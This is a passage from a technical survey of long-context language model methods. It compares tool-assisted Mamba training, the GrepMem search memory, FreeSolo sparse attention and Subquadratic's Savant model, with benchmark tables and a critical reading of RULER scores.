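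The theorem guarantees that suitable training data exist for every computable long-form task, but someone still has to supply examples of the right steps. The proof also uses a simple learning method that matches strings against the training data. Malach and colleagues believe a similar result holds for ordinary neural network training, but they haven't proved it.

To add 123 and 45, the trained model works like this:

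1. It places one pointer on the last digit of each number and reads 3 and 5.
2. It writes the note "8,0", for a digit of 8 and a carry of 0.
3. It moves both pointers left, reads 2 and 4, and writes "6,0". For the remaining 1, it writes "1,0".
4. It moves a pointer back through its notes and outputs the digits in reverse order: 1, 6, 8.

A Mamba trained this way on numbers of up to five digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. The next table gives results for other tasks. Each cell shows the largest problem size at which the model was at least 5 percent accurate, followed by its accuracy at that size. LSTM is an older recurrent design, and Pythia is a Transformer.

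| Task and largest training size | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by one digit, 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 500 digits, 100% | 20 digits, 79% |
| Multiplying by one or two digits, 10 digits | 1,000 digits, 100% | 100 digits, 100% | 14 digits, 12% |
| Evaluating a network of logical operations, 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes, 98% | 1,000 nodes, 100% | 1,000 nodes, 5% |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle, 8 disks | 12 disks, 49% | 8 disks, 100% | 8 disks, 100% |

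Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks takes at least 4,095 moves, about 16 times the 255 needed for eight, so the Hanoi result may be less weak than it looks. However, it is the best of ten training runs.

These successes fall within the theorem's limit. A 1,000-digit sum contains about 3,300 bits, which would fit into 208 state values at 16 bits each. By the same count, the state of the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 could hold a sum of about 60 million digits. Yet models trained on addition without tools, or with only one tool call, barely generalized to longer numbers. In practice, the tool probably helps mainly by breaking a long problem into similar small steps, each of which needs only a few recent tokens.

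Mamba kept following the procedure far beyond its training lengths, which the Transformer couldn't do even with the same tool. In this narrow sense, Mamba's usable length grew. But the tool stored the digits, so the experiment isn't evidence of better recall.

Malach and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more realistic task, where 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba and Pythia models had to pass a missing variable through all the functions of a program that needed it. They trained the models on about 100,000 examples from each of three kinds of agent, with programs of up to 16 functions. When both models imitated an existing coding agent, Pythia did better on small programs. On larger programs, Mamba stayed more accurate if it had learned to work step by step, but failed if it had learned to print every file and then write all the changes at once.

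*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) presents GrepMem, an even simpler system that saves an agent's complete history in a plain text file and lets the model search it for patterns of characters. After reinforcement learning with this tool, Qwen3.5-9B scored 95 to 97 percent on ContextBench, compared with at most 21 percent for methods that summarize or discard old material. Unlike NoteBank, GrepMem doesn't have to predict which passages will matter, but the model has to think of a pattern that occurs in the right passage. This is easy for a name or an identifier and harder for a theme.

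### Selecting from a stored context

Sparse attention builds the search into the model's layers. In Shi and Price (2026), *FreeSolo*, each head in the linear-time version does the following:

1. It uses ordinary attention for the last 512 tokens.
2. It divides the earlier text into cells of 32 tokens and computes two summaries of each cell: the average of its keys and the size of its largest key.
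3. It keeps the eight most recent cells and the 64 cells with the largest keys, and discards the rest.
4. For each new token, it compares the query with the average keys and picks the four best cells.
5. It applies attention to the original keys and values of the 128 tokens in those cells.

Only the 512-token window uses position encoding, so a longer text doesn't produce any unfamiliar angles.

Shi and Price trained models with about 740 million parameters on sequences of 4,096 tokens and tested three versions. The basic version scores every earlier cell. FreeSolo-Linear discards cells as described above. FreeSolo-Balanced keeps every cell and organizes them into search trees, so each query examines only a few branches. The table gives percentage scores at 16K tokens, four times the training length.

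| Version | Work for N tokens grows with | Stored text | Number in essays | Identifier in essays | All RULER tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeSolo | N² | All of it | 72 | 34 | 23.1 |
| FreeSolo-Linear | N | About 3,000 tokens per head | 81 | 40 | 22.3 |
| FreeSolo-Balanced | N log² N | All of it | 88 | 84 | 30.4 |

At 64K, FreeSolo-Linear found the number 53 percent of the time and the identifier 13 percent, compared with 28 and 4 percent for the basic version, which had discarded nothing. The right cell may be easier to pick when there are fewer to choose from. The balanced version's lead at 16K may come partly from its extra training, which gave more weight to repeated passages, and not only from its trees.

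The improvement over other linear-time designs is large. Raven, which stores information in 256 memory slots, averaged 12.8 on RULER at 16K, and Gated DeltaNet combined with attention to selected tokens averaged 2.8. No outside system does the retrieval, so the gain in length comes from the model itself. The gain is still small in absolute terms. FreeSolo-Linear averaged 32.0 at its training length, far below RULER's threshold of 85.6, so its effective length by that measure is under 4K.

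FreeSolo-Linear's memory is also fixed in size. It holds the keys and values of about 3,000 tokens, which makes it about 23 times as large as the state of a Mamba-2 layer of the same width, and it stores tokens exactly instead of adding them together. But a 64K-token text has 2,048 cells, and each head can keep only 72 of them.

### Linear compute with a growing memory

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) advertises a context of 4 million tokens and reports a score of 92.6 percent on RULER at that length. The company, which released the model on December 2, states that Savant's computation per token is the same at any length. That is also true of Mamba and RWKV, but Savant uses sparse attention, so its results are not evidence about what a recurrent state can hold.

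Computation per token can stay constant if each token consults a limited number of earlier ones. Memory is a separate matter. Subquadratic states that Savant can access information from anywhere in the context, and a sparse attention layer can only select an old token if its key and value are still stored. The store must therefore grow with the text. At 4 KB per token, the figure given earlier for a Transformer with a heavily reduced cache, 4 million tokens would take 16 GB. (Savant's own figure may be quite different.)

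Subquadratic has disclosed that its Savant model selects tokens by their content, that both selection and attention scale linearly, and that it trained the model directly on sequences of several million tokens. The company refers to a technical report on an earlier model, SubQ 1.1 Small, for its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, and describes Savant's version as new and more efficient. When reading a prompt, an attention layer needs 23 times less computation than ordinary attention at 128K tokens and 575 times less at 4 million. The first word of the answer appears after about 10 seconds at a million tokens and 45 seconds at 4 million. Both sets of figures are consistent with roughly linear scaling.

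The RULER score is well above the benchmark's usual threshold. It is an average of 13 tasks, so Savant could have failed one of them and still got this score, but it could not have failed all the tasks that involve the whole text. Even if it were perfect on the other 11, its two word-counting scores would average about 52 percent. Subquadratic's results table gives RULER only at 4 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much the score falls as the text grows. It also gives no RULER scores for competing models.

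### When the answer depends on the whole input

Retrieval works best when a few passages contain the answer. Shi and Price describe a case where FreeSolo-Linear fails, in which a long list of key-value pairs is followed by a question about one chosen at random. As the list grows, a fixed number of stored cells covers a smaller share of the possible questions. FreeSolo-Balanced solves this problem by keeping every cell, but each query still reads only four, so it is better suited to a question about one pair than to one about how many pairs have a certain property.

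*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) shows which tasks get worse results when a retrieval store replaces full attention in existing Transformers. With Llama-3.1-8B at 128K tokens, the average RULER score was about a point higher than with full attention. Scores rose by around ten points on tasks that require finding several separate facts, but fell on variable tracking, where each fact leads to the next. With Mistral-7B at 32K, the average fell by about eight points, with the largest losses on texts full of decoys and on word-counting tasks.

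For questions like these, the model has to go through the whole input and keep a running result. *Smooth Reading* does this with recurrent models, which process the text in several rounds instead of all at once. The memory needed can be small. For example, finding which of two categories is more common takes only two counts, however long the text is, provided that the question comes before the text.

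Malach and colleagues tested this on a task from the OOLONG benchmark. The model had to decide whether questions on a certain topic were more common before or after a given date. It called a tool to fetch one example at a time and wrote notes on each. Mamba and Pythia did about equally well on inputs of up to 5 examples, the longest used in training, and Mamba did better on longer ones. But the longest test inputs had only 25 examples, and both models had learned from programmed demonstrations of the right procedure. For a new kind of question, a model would have to work out what to count without a demonstration.
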